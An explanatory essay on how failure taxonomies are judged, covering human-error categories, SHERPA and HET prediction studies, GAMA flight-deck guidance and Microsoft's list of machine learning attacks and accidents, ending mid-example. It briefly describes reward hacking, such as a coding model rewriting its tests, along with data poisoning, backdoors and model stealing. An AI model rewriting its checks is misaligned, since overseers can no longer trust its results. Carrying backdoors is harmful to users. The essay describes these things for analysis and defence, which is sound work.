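# Taxonomies of machine learning failures and their use in design

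## What a failure taxonomy is for and how one can be judged

A failure taxonomy is an organised set of defined failure modes, which are recurring ways in which a system departs from what it should do. The word is also used loosely for flat lists. There are many taxonomies of machine learning failures. Microsoft publishes one that separates attacks from accidents, the American non-profit MITRE keeps a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by the part of the design that causes them. These taxonomies are meant to help people who build new systems repeat fewer old failures. Whether a taxonomy can help with that depends on what its categories describe, because the same failure can be described in several ways.

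Waymo, an American company that runs driverless taxis, had such a failure in the autumn of 2025. What happened was that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, then move off before the lights went out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, also gives a cause. The software had long contained a feature to keep the cars from holding up buses. A release of 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, it sometimes computed that the waiting car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The harm was a higher risk of collision and 12 traffic citations, though no collision occurred.

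A regulator considering a recall of 3,067 cars will care most about the harm, while the engineer needs the cause. Here the fix followed almost directly from the cause. Waymo changed the software so that getting out of a bus's way no longer took priority over waiting for it. In a later Waymo recall, the cause was missing from the report. An empty car on a 40 mph road had detected flood water in April 2026, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records this behaviour and the danger, loss of control, but no cause, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars away from fast roads that might flood. Even when a cause is known, it may not explain every failure. In January 2026, two months after Waymo had updated every affected car, the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, was still looking for the probable cause of further school-bus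 incidents in Austin, Texas.

The psychologist James Reason writes in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* that human errors can be classified by intention, action, outcome or context, depending on which of these interests the classifier. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster suffers mild embarrassment, while an operator who moves the wrong control in a nuclear plant may help to cause a disaster. A classification by intention would treat these as the same error, even though their outcomes are very different.

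In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) applied this approach to AI. They classify each failure by its consequences, by agency (from accident to malice), by how preventable it was, and by the stage of development at which it was introduced. In one case, an Uber car's software dismissed a pedestrian as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky, and the crash was fatal. They code this failure as physical harm to an individual, caused by negligence, preventable with some difficulty, and introduced during testing. These codes may help someone apportion responsibility. But an engineer would want to change the trade-off between a smooth ride and the risk of missing a pedestrian, which appears only in their description of the crash.

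### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The best-known categories of human error start from intention. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the American cognitive scientist Donald Norman examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection. He defined a slip as an action the person did not intend. He set aside errors of goal-setting and decision, usually called mistakes, in which people do what they meant to do but the plan is wrong.

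Norman explained his categories by supposing that people store practised actions as units, which he called schemas. In his theory, an intention activates many schemas at once, and each one runs when the situation matches its conditions well enough. A slip can start when a person forms the intention, when schemas are activated or when they are triggered. He preferred this approach to sorting errors by outward form, for example as omissions or substitutions, because such lists did not help explain the underlying mechanism and soon grew unwieldy.

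Some of Norman's categories suggest a change to the device fairly directly. A mode error happens when someone misjudges a device's state. Norman describes an experimental text editor with separate modes for text and commands, where typing "edit" in the wrong mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the means of undoing the damage. The designer can reduce the number of modes or add an indicator that makes the current one obvious. A description error happens when a person's idea of the target is too loose, as when someone puts the lid of a sugar bowl on a coffee cup with the same size of opening. Course slides from Georgia Tech (2007) pair this category with making objects easier to tell apart. Norman himself addressed how to get from category to design in *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (1983).

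*Error by design*, by Stanton and Baber, describes an older case from aviation. In the 1940s, Alphonse Chapanis asked why pilots who had just landed often retracted the landing gear when they meant to move the flaps. He found that the two controls were identical toggle switches, side by side. He proposed either separating and coding the switches or making the landing-gear switch inoperable after landing. The second option is a forcing function, a constraint that blocks the wrong action however inattentive the user is.

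Reason divides Norman's slips further and calls failures of memory "lapses". Forgetting to put water in the coffee maker is a lapse in Reason's scheme, while Norman uses the same example and classes it as a slip in which a step is skipped. A coffee maker that will not heat with an empty tank is again a forcing function. An example of a mistake is turning the thermostat to its maximum in the belief that the room will warm up faster. The person does exactly what they intended, but in most homes the heating runs no harder. Blocking the action would not help, because on another day the person may want the maximum temperature. A display of how long the room will take to reach the chosen temperature would correct the belief.

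Mistakes are also harder to catch than slips. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason as saying that they can go unnoticed for long periods, and that people may dispute them even after they are detected. Norman's account of feedback suggests that this is because people notice a slip by comparing what happened with what they intended, and when the plan itself is wrong, the two may match.

Some people in ergonomics are dissatisfied with this tradition. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a review of 60 years of theories and methods, reports doubts about whether the human error approach has helped people understand accidents, and discusses why it is hard to reconcile with a view of whole systems. Chapanis made a similar point when he wrote that "pilot error" was really "designer error".

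### Trained models and agents

In ordinary software a programmer writes rules such as "if the tank is empty, do not heat", whereas in machine learning the programmer writes a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for setting them. To make a program that can tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, engineers collect thousands of labelled pictures, called training data. The procedure runs a picture through the formula, compares the output with the label, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. After many rounds the engineers stop, and the formula with its final parameters is called a trained model. The language models behind chatbots are trained by a broadly similar procedure, but they have billions of parameters and learn largely by predicting the next piece of a text.

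Nobody wrote the rules a machine learning model uses to separate cats from dogs, so when it fails there is no faulty line of code to correct. Engineers can add training data, change the score that training tries to increase, add ordinary software to check the model, or stop using it where it does badly. They usually can't work out from the model's parameters how it will behave on a new kind of input, so they have to test it.

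Training brings its own failure modes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a pedestrian detector trained on daytime pictures is used at night. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure of success without doing what the designers wanted. For example, a coding model scored on how many tests its program passes might learn to rewrite the tests.

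An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, someone might ask it to find the cheapest refundable flight. A language model produces an instruction, such as a search on a website, and ordinary software runs the search and returns the result. The model then produces the next instruction, and so on until the task ends. The record of these steps is called a trace. A wrong date at step 3 may do no visible damage until step 30, so anyone classifying the failure must first decide which step to classify.

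The human categories do not fit these systems neatly. Slips and mistakes differ in whether the action matched the person's own plan. Engineers can generally compare a trained model's behaviour only with what the designers wanted, and that comparison does not distinguish slips from mistakes.

### Four tests

A designer can judge a taxonomy by coverage, by agreement between coders, by advance prediction and by its link to a remedy.

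Coverage is the share of observed failures that fit some category. It is the easiest of the four to achieve, because adding an "other" category raises it to 100 per cent.

Coders are people who read an incident and assign it a category, and two coders agree when they assign the same incident the same category. Low agreement is a serious defect because it means the category depends on who did the sorting. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that their own ratings of agency and preventability involve unavoidable subjectivity. High agreement does not show that a taxonomy is valid. Stanton and Baber repeat a rule from psychological testing that a valid method cannot have poor reliability, but a very reliable method can have little validity.

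Advance prediction means naming, before anyone uses a system, the specific failures that later occur in it. Waymo's engineers identified the school-bus behaviour in October 2025, after the new software was on the road, while analysing a rise in such events. A list with the entry "fails to yield" would have covered the failure by then, but predicting it would have required someone to foresee, before the August release, that the new prediction method could make the courtesy feature conflict with the duty to wait. Stanton and Baber call studying errors only afterwards the "autopsy" approach, and had heard of manufacturers whose error analysis consisted of a list of customer complaints. Researchers in their field have compared predicted with observed errors on vending and ticket machines, among others.

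A taxonomy links failures to remedies if a designer can work out what to change from a failure's category. The category "omission" lacks this link. Reason explains that people may leave out an action because they never planned it, because they forgot the intention, because it dropped out during execution, or because a check on progress missed the gap. A reminder would help someone who forgot the intention, but not someone who never planned the action.

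### Measuring agreement and prediction

Raw agreement between coders flatters a taxonomy. If two coders each put 90 per cent of incidents into one category at random, they will still agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the share of items on which the coders agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each category. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and a kappa of 0 means the coders agree no more often than chance would produce.

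Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces. One calls 6 of them abnormal and the other 9. They agree on 17, so observed agreement (Po) is 0.85. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.45 for "abnormal" plus 0.70 × 0.55 for "normal", or 0.52. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.69. Researchers often call values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", following a scale by Landis and Koch. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses that scale but describes its boundaries as arbitrary.

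Prediction needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of failures that occurred which the analyst had predicted. The false alarm rate is the share of possible failures that did not occur which the analyst had nevertheless predicted. The sensitivity index combines them:

SI = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

A perfect analyst has a hit rate of 1, a false alarm rate of 0 and an SI of 1. An analyst who guesses, predicting each possible failure with the same probability q whether or not it will happen, has a hit rate and a false alarm rate that both equal q on average. The q cancels, so SI averages 0.5. Predicting everything or nothing also gives 0.5.

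An invented example applies the four tests together. A hotel chain's staff sort 40 recorded chatbot failures into "wrong answer", "no answer" and "late answer". Every failure fits a category, so coverage is 100 per cent. Two coders agree on 38 of the 40, and each files 24 under "wrong answer", 10 under "no answer" and 6 under "late answer". Observed agreement (Po) is 0.95, agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.445, and kappa is 0.91, which is excellent.

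The chain then decides to let the chatbot handle ten new kinds of request, such as changing a date or ordering a cot. Ten requests and three categories make 30 possible failures. The categories give the designer no reason to expect one of these rather than another, so she predicts all 30. After the launch, 6 occur. Her hit rate is 6 out of 6, her false alarm rate 24 out of 24, and her SI 0.5. A colleague knows that the booking system expects the month before the day, while most guests write the day first. He predicts 8 failures, of which 5 occur, for a hit rate of 0.83, a false alarm rate of 3 out of 24 and an SI of 0.85. He could not have learned this fact about the booking system from the taxonomy.

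His score also depends on how many possible failures someone listed. Stanton and Baber calculate the number of correct rejections by subtracting from a theoretical maximum, which is partly the analyst's choice. If the chain had extended its list to 300 by adding failures that nobody would expect, the same 8 predictions would have given him an SI of 0.91.

The link to a remedy is also missing. Some of the 24 wrong answers may come from the chatbot's outdated price list, some from training data that described last year's cancellation policy, and some from guests' use of a language that was rare in its training data. Replacing the price list takes a minute. The other repairs could take weeks, and the staff would have to reopen all 24 cases to find out which repairs they needed.

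## How well human error taxonomies predict errors at an interface

The staff of the invented hotel chain had categories of failure but no description of the task to apply them to. Ergonomists who try to predict human error start by describing the task as a series of small steps, then ask which errors from a fixed list a person could make at each step. One of the best-tested methods of this kind is the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), which comes from the nuclear and petrochemical industries of the 1980s.

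### SHERPA step by step

The analyst starts with a hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into smaller and smaller subtasks until each step at the bottom is a single act, such as turning a knob. The analyst then puts each of these steps into one of five classes of behaviour. Each class has its own error modes, which are categories of human error that apply to a single step, and there are 24 error modes in total.

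| Class of behaviour | Example | Error modes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pressing a button | Too long or too short; mistimed; wrong direction; too little or too much; misaligned; right action on wrong object; wrong action on right object; omitted; incomplete; wrong action on wrong object |
| Checking | Going through a procedural check | Omitted; incomplete; right check on wrong object; wrong check on right object; mistimed; wrong check on wrong object |
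| Retrieval | Getting information from a screen | Not obtained; wrong information obtained; incomplete |
| Communication | Talking to another party | Not communicated; wrong information communicated; incomplete |
| Selection | Choosing between alternatives | Omitted; wrong selection |

The classes save some work, since the analyst asks three questions instead of 24 about a step in which someone only reads a number off a screen. For each mode, she judges whether the error is credible, meaning possible at this step. If it is, she writes down what the person would do, what would follow, and at which later step the person could correct the error. She rates the error's probability and criticality as low, medium or high, and proposes a remedy.

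Harris, Stanton and colleagues (2005), in *Using SHERPA to Predict Design-Induced Error on the Flight Deck*, applied the method to an automatic landing. The autopilot flies the aircraft to the runway along a radio beam called the glideslope, while the pilots set speed, heading and altitude on a control panel. One step is to dial in a lower airspeed. Because this step is an action, the analyst checks it against the method's ten action error modes. "Wrong direction" covers a pilot who turns the speed knob the wrong way, so that the aircraft speeds up instead of slowing down. "Right action on wrong object" covers a pilot who turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob. If he wanted 150 knots and the autopilot has not yet locked on to the beam, the aircraft will turn towards a compass heading of 150 degrees and leave the glideslope.

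In the worked example, this second error has medium probability and high criticality, and the pilot can recover from it immediately. The remedies are clearer labels and more space between the controls. When Harris and colleagues surveyed pilots who flew the aircraft, 78.3 per cent said they had made this error. The error closely resembles the one Chapanis traced in the 1940s to identical flap and landing-gear switches.

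"Wrong object" is about as vague on its own as the hotel chain's "wrong answer". It becomes useful when the analyst applies it to a particular knob, because she then has to look at the other controls a pilot might confuse with that knob.

### Eight novices and 46 pilots

The study followed a 1996 report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The report, written after several accidents involving highly automated airliners, recommended that certification include a check for errors a flight deck's design might provoke. Several methods for predicting errors existed, but nobody had validated one for aviation.

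Harris and colleagues trained eight engineering graduates, who were not experts in aviation or human factors, on tasks from outside aviation. The graduates then received a finished task analysis of an automatic approach to New Orleans, photographs of the controls, a demonstration in Microsoft's flight simulator and the list of error modes. Each graduate predicted the pilots' errors twice, four weeks apart.

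Separately, the researchers sent pilots at three British airlines a questionnaire with 70 yes-or-no items about the flight deck's interface, asking whether they had ever made each error and whether they knew of a colleague who had. Forty-six pilots replied and together reported 57 types of error. Besides errors with the heading knob, 45.7 per cent had flown with the wrong air pressure set, 39.1 per cent had turned the speed knob the wrong way, and 19.6 per cent had not put the landing gear down until someone reminded them.

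The first analyst's first attempt illustrates the scoring. This analyst predicted 71 of the errors that pilots reported and missed 32, which is a hit rate of 71/103, or 0.69. Of the 269 possible errors that no pilot reported, the analyst predicted 66 and correctly left out 203, so the false alarm rate is 66/269, or 0.25. The sensitivity index is then:

SI = (0.69 + 1 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.72

The eight analysts had a mean SI of 0.68 on the first attempt and 0.71 on the second, where guessing would give 0.5. Individual scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. The average underlying rates show their performance more clearly. On the first attempt, the analysts caught 55 per cent of the errors on average, with a false alarm rate of 19 per cent. On the second, four weeks later, they caught 65 per cent, with a false alarm rate of 22 per cent.

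Part of the improvement came from predicting more errors. The fourth analyst went from predicting 138 of the 373 possible errors to predicting 214. The hit rate rose from 0.60 to 0.94, the false alarm rate from 0.28 to 0.43, and the SI from 0.66 to 0.76. Harris and colleagues argue that more false alarms are acceptable in a safety-critical industry if hits also increase. That seems reasonable for an airliner, but someone still has to review the 116 predicted errors that no pilot reported.

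Individual analysts were moderately consistent with themselves over the four weeks, with a correlation of about 0.7 between their two attempts. This correlation does not measure how well different people agree when they classify past accidents with schemes such as HFACS.

The paper's most impressive figure is hard to reconcile with its other results. Harris and colleagues also pooled the predictions, counting an error as predicted if at least one analyst had named it. They report 52 hits, 5 misses, 4 false alarms and 179 correct rejections, and put the validity at "circa 0.9", though the counts give 0.95. Pooling in this way can only add false alarms, yet single analysts had between 27 and 116 of them. One analyst had 98 hits, but the pooled table contains only 57 errors that occurred. The pooled table also covers 240 possible errors, while nearly all the analysts' rows cover 373. So the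 researchers must have counted the pooled errors differently, perhaps by merging similar entries.

The individual results contain a smaller mismatch. In the text, the researchers give "circa 0.6" as the typical score of a single analyst, but the means in their table are 0.68 and 0.71. Recalculating from the counts confirms the table. One row adds up to 493 possible errors instead of 373, which looks like a misprint, but correcting it would only move the first mean from 0.68 to 0.69. A score of about 0.7 for a briefly trained novice is therefore the result to rely on, and it is not comparable with the pooled 0.95.

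### What the pilots' answers can show

Even the 0.7 depends on what pilots noticed, remembered and were willing to report. Slips are easier to notice than mistakes, in which the plan itself is wrong, so such a survey probably under-reports mistakes. None of the 46 pilots admitted to moving the flap lever when they meant to move the speed brake, but 6.5 per cent knew of someone who had.

A more serious problem is that the researchers based the questionnaire's list of possible errors partly on the same task analysis that they gave the analysts. If they had left a step out of the task analysis, the analysts could not have predicted errors at that step, and the questionnaire would not have covered it either. This makes the hit rate look better than it would against a fully independent record. The researchers reduced the problem by adding errors from observed flights and interviews, and by leaving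 space for pilots to write in others.

For false alarms, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A false alarm here is a predicted error that none of the 46 pilots reported, and with more pilots, some of these might have been hits. The yes-or-no format also ignores how often errors happen and how serious they are. An error that a pilot made once in ten years counts as much as one he makes every month, and a misread flap position counts as much as forgotten landing gear.

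The aircraft was also already in service, so this was not strictly advance prediction, but it is a reasonable substitute because the researchers collected the survey independently of the predictions. A designer would have to make the same judgements from drawings, without photographs of a finished cockpit. She would also have to write her own task analysis, which takes time and requires some knowledge of how to fly the aircraft.

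### A list made for the flight deck

Several of the same researchers then developed a method specifically for cockpits, the Human Error Template (HET). The analyst goes through a single list of errors for each step of the task:

- fail to execute
- execution incomplete
- wrong direction
- wrong task
- task repeated
- wrong interface element
- too early
- too late
- too much
- too little
- misread information

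*Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)* (Stanton, Harris and colleagues, 2006) compared HET with SHERPA and two other methods from outside aviation, human error HAZOP and HEIST. HET best predicted the errors pilots reported from the approach and landing of an automated airliner.

*Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2009) again compared HET with three other methods on an approach and landing, and the analysts who used HET made the most accurate predictions. HET, which was made for the flight deck, did better than the other methods in both studies.

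This advantage may not come from knowledge of aviation. Little in the wording of HET's modes is specific to aircraft, and most of them have a counterpart in SHERPA. The main differences are that HET leaves out SHERPA's communication modes, adds "task repeated", and does not group errors by type of behaviour. A short list that applies to every step may be easier to use.

The 2009 study also pooled the predictions of several analysts who had used different methods. The pooled predictions were no better than HET alone, but better than any of the other three methods alone. The researchers still recommend using several analysts and a range of methods.

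### What the remedy column is worth

SHERPA's last column is for remedies, but a study of pharmacies suggests that the link from a failure to a remedy is not automatic and depends heavily on who fills the column in. In *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, Ashour, Phipps and Ashcroft (2022) trained seven experienced English pharmacists in the method and went through the whole task of dispensing a prescription with them. The group identified 88 potential errors and proposed 35 remedies. The most common type of error was an omitted check, with 19 instances.

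The researchers then graded the remedies on a scale from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which ranks a remedy higher the less it relies on people changing their behavior. Only 5 of the 35 were strong, such as making sure that each patient has a single profile on the computer. Another 14 were intermediate, such as scanning bar codes to check the medicine. The other 16 were weak, and half of those were training, education or notices. The pharmacists proposed no forcing functions.

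SHERPA's categories did not cause this by ruling out better ideas. For a missed check on drug interactions, the group suggested both wall posters about the importance of checking and doing the check at the computer. The category "check omitted" fits both remedies equally well. Ashour and colleagues suspect that the pharmacists had little training in ergonomics, or kept to measures within their own control. Nobody mentioned robotic dispensing, for example.

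The pharmacists also disagreed about how likely and how serious the errors were. Printing "two tablets four times a day" instead of "one tablet" on a box of paracetamol ranked low, but the same error would rank high for a patient with liver trouble. The researchers therefore treat the ratings as averages. They did not compare the 88 predictions with errors the pharmacies later made, so the study provides evidence about how people use the method but little about its accuracy.

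### An error predicted from a theory of memory

An analyst using SHERPA or HET can list omission as a possible error for almost any action, but some omissions are much more likely than others. Psychologists have a theory about one kind, called post-completion errors. People tend to forget a step that comes after they have achieved their goal. For example, they take their copies and leave the original in the photocopier, or take the drink from a vending machine and leave the change.

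*The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which Byrne and Bovair tested an explanation of postcompletion errors in 1997. Participants played a computer game in which they destroyed enemy ships. They had to switch on a device called the tracker to fire, and switch it off once the ship was gone. Some players had to remember letters at the same time. Byrne and Bovair also measured each player's working memory, the limited store in which people hold what they are currently dealing with.

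Players with a high working memory capacity and no letters to remember forgot the tracker about 15 per cent of the time, while those with a low capacity and letters to remember forgot it about 75 per cent of the time. Byrne and Bovair argue that the last subgoal is easily lost from working memory once the main goal has been achieved, especially when memory is already full.

Li and colleagues drew a more specific prediction from a related theory, in which each step of a practised routine reminds a person of the next. They predicted that people would forget the last step more often when interrupted just before it than when interrupted earlier, because after an earlier interruption they still perform the second-to-last step, which reminds them of the last. They had students run a simulated doughnut machine that needed cleaning after each order, and interrupted some of the orders with a 75-second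 packing task. As predicted, the students forgot the cleaning significantly more often when interrupted right before it than when interrupted elsewhere. The same effect appeared for some, but not all, of the other errors in the task.

Later experiments with the tracker game tested ways to prevent the error. Byrne and Davis tried praise, reports of poor performance and retraining, but none worked better than practice alone. When they changed the task so that players had to switch the tracker off before the task was complete, the error disappeared. Chung and Byrne found that a visual cue immediately before the step also eliminated the error, while a static cue that appeared earlier had no reliable effect. Designers can reorder the steps on everyday machines too. For example, a cash machine can return the card before it hands over the money, so that customers don't have to remember the card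 after they have their money.

The label "omission" gives a designer little help, because Reason has four explanations for it. "Post-completion error" is a kind of omission whose definition includes the cause, so a designer can identify both the step at risk and the change to make. An analyst who knew the theory could mark one omission in a task as likely instead of marking all of them as possible, which ought to reduce false alarms.

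However, the theory covers only a small part of what goes wrong. The pilots who forgot their landing gear did so before they had achieved their goal, so the theory would not have predicted that error. The experiments also used games designed to provoke an error that is uncommon in ordinary life. They show when the error becomes more likely, but the 75 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often people leave originals in photocopiers.

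### Labels and explanations

Some safety researchers think classifying errors is a poor way to learn from them. In *Disinheriting Fitts and Jones '47*, Dekker associates both error classification and punishing individuals with an "old view" of human error that he wants his field to give up. He would rather study how people create safety when resources are short and goals conflict, and how this process breaks down.

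One of his objections is that a label can be mistaken for an explanation. An investigator who writes "right action on wrong object" has described the event in technical language. Because the phrase sounds like a finding, the investigator may not ask why the pilot reached for that knob.

Another is that the number of errors is a poor measure of safety. Dekker (2006) writes in *Doctors Are More Dangerous Than Gun Owners* that counting errors upholds "an illusion of rationality and control", although he also discusses the difficulty of proposing an alternative. The landing survey gives his view some support. Thirty-six of the 46 pilots had at some time turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob, and all of them had survived.

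Another objection is that task analysis splits work into separate steps. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* distinguishes complicated systems from complex ones. Engineers can take apart a complicated system, such as a jumbo jet, analyse the pieces and put it together again. Once people are part of the system it becomes complex, and on this view it can only be studied whole. In SHERPA, however, the analyst breaks the crew's work down step by step. The pharmacists' task analysis had this weakness because it put dispensing in a fixed order, while in practice pharmacists juggle several tasks and rearrange the steps.

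The best reply to the first objection is that prediction can be tested. If error modes were only labels for events that had already happened, people who used them to predict errors they had not seen should score about 0.5, but the novices scored about 0.7. However, Harris and colleagues had no comparison group that looked at the same photographs and task analysis without the list of error modes, so some of the novices' score may reflect what any sensible engineer would notice about two similar knobs. The 2009 comparison helps a little, because HET did better than the other methods, which suggests that the choice of method makes some difference.

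The purpose of the classification also matters. SHERPA's remedies for the speed step are all changes to the cockpit, so here the method directs attention to the designer and away from punishing the pilot. Dekker himself is a co-author of both HET papers. This suggests that a list of errors is less objectionable when people use it to look for faults in a design, though it doesn't show that he was wrong about accident investigation.

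His point about labels still applies to many of the entries in the lists. HET sorts errors by their outward form, an approach Norman had rejected. A designer can use the label "wrong interface element" to decide where to look, but she has to find the reason for the error herself. The objection is much weaker for the post-completion error, because researchers specified its mechanism first and then tested it.

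### Predicted errors in aircraft certification

American regulators now require flight deck equipment on large aircraft to help a trained crew, as far as practicable, manage the errors one can reasonably expect in service. Europe has a similar rule. In 2023, after reviewing the reports that followed the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, pointed out that the industry had long lacked guidance on how to analyse such errors.

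GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) proposes a method for predicting flight crew errors. Manufacturers can use it voluntarily, both to develop an aircraft and to support their case for certification. The procedure resembles SHERPA. A team analyses the crew's tasks, drawing on knowledge of human factors, flying, system design and system safety. It chooses an error taxonomy, preferably one already validated in a peer-reviewed publication, and considers every error mode in that taxonomy for each action. GAMA uses HET's eleven modes as its example.

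From there the procedure differs from SHERPA, because GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of a crew error. The team instead judges an error by the severity of its consequences. For each phase of flight, it describes what the error would lead to without safeguards and then with them. In normal conditions, an error is acceptable if the worst outcome with safeguards is "Major" or less. If that outcome is "Hazardous" or "Catastrophic", the design needs more work.

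This means that false alarms create a lot of extra work. GAMA's sample worksheet has ten phases of flight, from start-up to shutdown, so a single predicted error can require twenty descriptions. The team can reduce the number by excluding errors that are not "reasonably expected in service". GAMA counts operating a similar control next to the right one as an expected error, but not pressing a button instead of turning a knob. Deciding which errors to exclude again relies on the analysts' judgement.

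GAMA's treatment of remedies would also change the entry for the heading knob. GAMA separates safeguards that make an error less likely from those that limit its effects, such as an interlock that blocks a wrong input or an alert that lets the crew notice and correct the error. Physical separation of controls, one of the two remedies in the SHERPA example, only makes the error less likely, so it does not lower the severity rating. A manufacturer would first have to show that the crew would notice the unwanted turn and correct it in time. If the outcome was still hazardous after every practicable safeguard that limits effects, the manufacturer could argue that separating the knobs had made the error too unlikely to expect in service.

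GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, which leaves Dekker's concern about whole systems largely unanswered. Analysis can find some errors that tests would miss, because many errors are too rare to turn up in a simulator session and asking pilots to commit them deliberately could distort the result. But GAMA does not expect analysis to replace testing, which may still be necessary to find out whether the team has overlooked any errors. It also advises manufacturers to collect errors from aircraft in service and add them to the analysis, because pilots often interpret indications in ways that surprise the designers.

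## Microsoft's lists of intentional and unintentional failures

Analysts who use SHERPA or HET assume that the pilot means well, but designers of machine learning systems can't assume this about every user. By 2019, researchers had written more than 200 papers in two years on attacks on such systems, and engineers, lawyers and policymakers had trouble keeping up. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard listed attacks and accidents together in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) to give these professions a shared vocabulary.

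Microsoft calls a failure intentional if an adversary tries to subvert the system, for example to force a wrong answer, work out private training data or steal the model. It calls a failure unintentional if the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". That phrase suits reward hacking, where the system scores well on the stated measure. It describes less well a model that misreads a blurred photograph, because that answer is wrong.

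### Eleven attacks and six accidents

| Attack | What the attacker does | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Alters an input to get the answer she wants | No |
| Poisoning | Contaminates the training | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers private features used in the model through careful queries | No |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether a given record was in the training data | No |
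| Model stealing | Recreates the model by querying it | No |
| Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task its creators never intended | No |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Misleads the system with an object, such as special glasses that defeat face recognition | No |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | Uses her position as provider to extract a customer's data | Yes |
| Attacking the supply chain | Tampers with a model that other people download | Yes |
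| Backdoor | Trains a model for someone else and hides a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in software the system relies on | Yes |

Siva Kumar and colleagues record three more facts about each attack. The first is which security property it compromises: confidentiality (only authorised people can see the data and the model), integrity (only they can modify the system) or availability (they can reach it when they need it). The second is how much the attacker has to know. In a black-box attack she only sends queries and sees the answers, while in a white-box attack she knows the algorithm or can read the model's code. The third is whether she breaks the usual rules of access.

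The access field is probably the most useful to a designer. It reads "No" for seven of the eleven attacks, which means that the attacker does only what an ordinary user may do. In one experiment that the paper describes, researchers corrupted 8 per cent of the training data for a model that sets doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the dose changed by about 75 per cent for half of the patients. In another, researchers copied a commercial credit-risk model with 1,150 ordinary queries in under ten minutes. Passwords and permissions do little against an attacker who already has a legitimate account, so a designer who sees "No" knows to look for other defences.

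The property field is less reliable. The paper defines integrity as a guarantee that only authorised parties can modify the system, but it classifies perturbation as an integrity violation, even though the attacker modifies only her own query, not the system.

The list of unintentional failures is much less detailed than the list of intentional ones. Each of its six entries has a definition and an example, and all six list "safety of the system" as what the failure compromises.

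| Accident | Definition | What the entry describes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system acts in unintended ways because the stated reward differs from the true one | A cause |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | An outcome |
| Distributional shifts | The system does well in the environment where its makers tested it but can't adapt to another | A condition |
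| Natural adversarial examples | The system misreads an unaltered input that someone found by searching for hard cases | How people found the failure |
| Common corruption | The system can't handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | A condition |
| Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in the realistic conditions it is meant for | An omission by the developers |

The right-hand column is not part of the paper, and it shows a problem with the entries. Two people can describe the same accident correctly and choose different entries, because one reports what happened and the other reports what led to it. The definition of natural adversarial examples also gives the wrong cause, that the system fails "owing to" hard negative mining. Hard negative mining is a search for inputs that a model gets wrong, so it reveals the weakness but doesn't cause it. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*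 (2026), a later taxonomy, avoids this confusion by recording types of fault, symptoms and root causes separately.

The paper prescribes no technical mitigations for either kind of failure. Siva Kumar and colleagues explain that defences depend on the situation and on the threats a team expects. They refer engineers to a companion threat model to plan countermeasures where any exist.

### Changes to Microsoft's own process

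Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted the list to change how engineers work, and they report that it did. They tried an early version with security and machine learning teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments. Developers and lawyers tended to treat the new failures as familiar software attacks such as data theft, so the group revised the list to make the differences clearer.

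Microsoft then changed its development process company-wide. According to the paper, every engineer there who builds machine learning systems now has a threat model to work through before a launch. Security incident responders have a standard way to classify weaknesses in these systems and a severity scale, called a bug bar, that rates them "critical", "important" and so on alongside ordinary software vulnerabilities.

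These are real changes in procedure, and few publishers of taxonomies can point to anything similar. But the paper has no figures on how many failures engineers found with the threat model, how many of those they would have found anyway, or whether Microsoft's products failed less often afterwards. Infobae's *Microsoft ajusta sus reglas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes the company's latest report on responsible AI, which also covers effort rather than outcomes. In it, Microsoft says it trained about 20,000 engineers, policy staff and customers in a year, consulted more than 250 clinicians about a health product, and added threat modelling designed for agents. To measure an outcome, Microsoft could give the same design to two groups of engineers, only one of which has the list, and later compare their predictions with the failures that occur.

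### A chest X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital group trains a model to flag signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays. The training images come from the radiology department, where most patients walk in and stand in front of a fixed machine. The group now wants to use the model on its wards, and the model's designer goes through the six accidents to find out what might go wrong.

She can skip reward hacking and side effects. The paper defines both for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward, but her model learned from labelled pictures.

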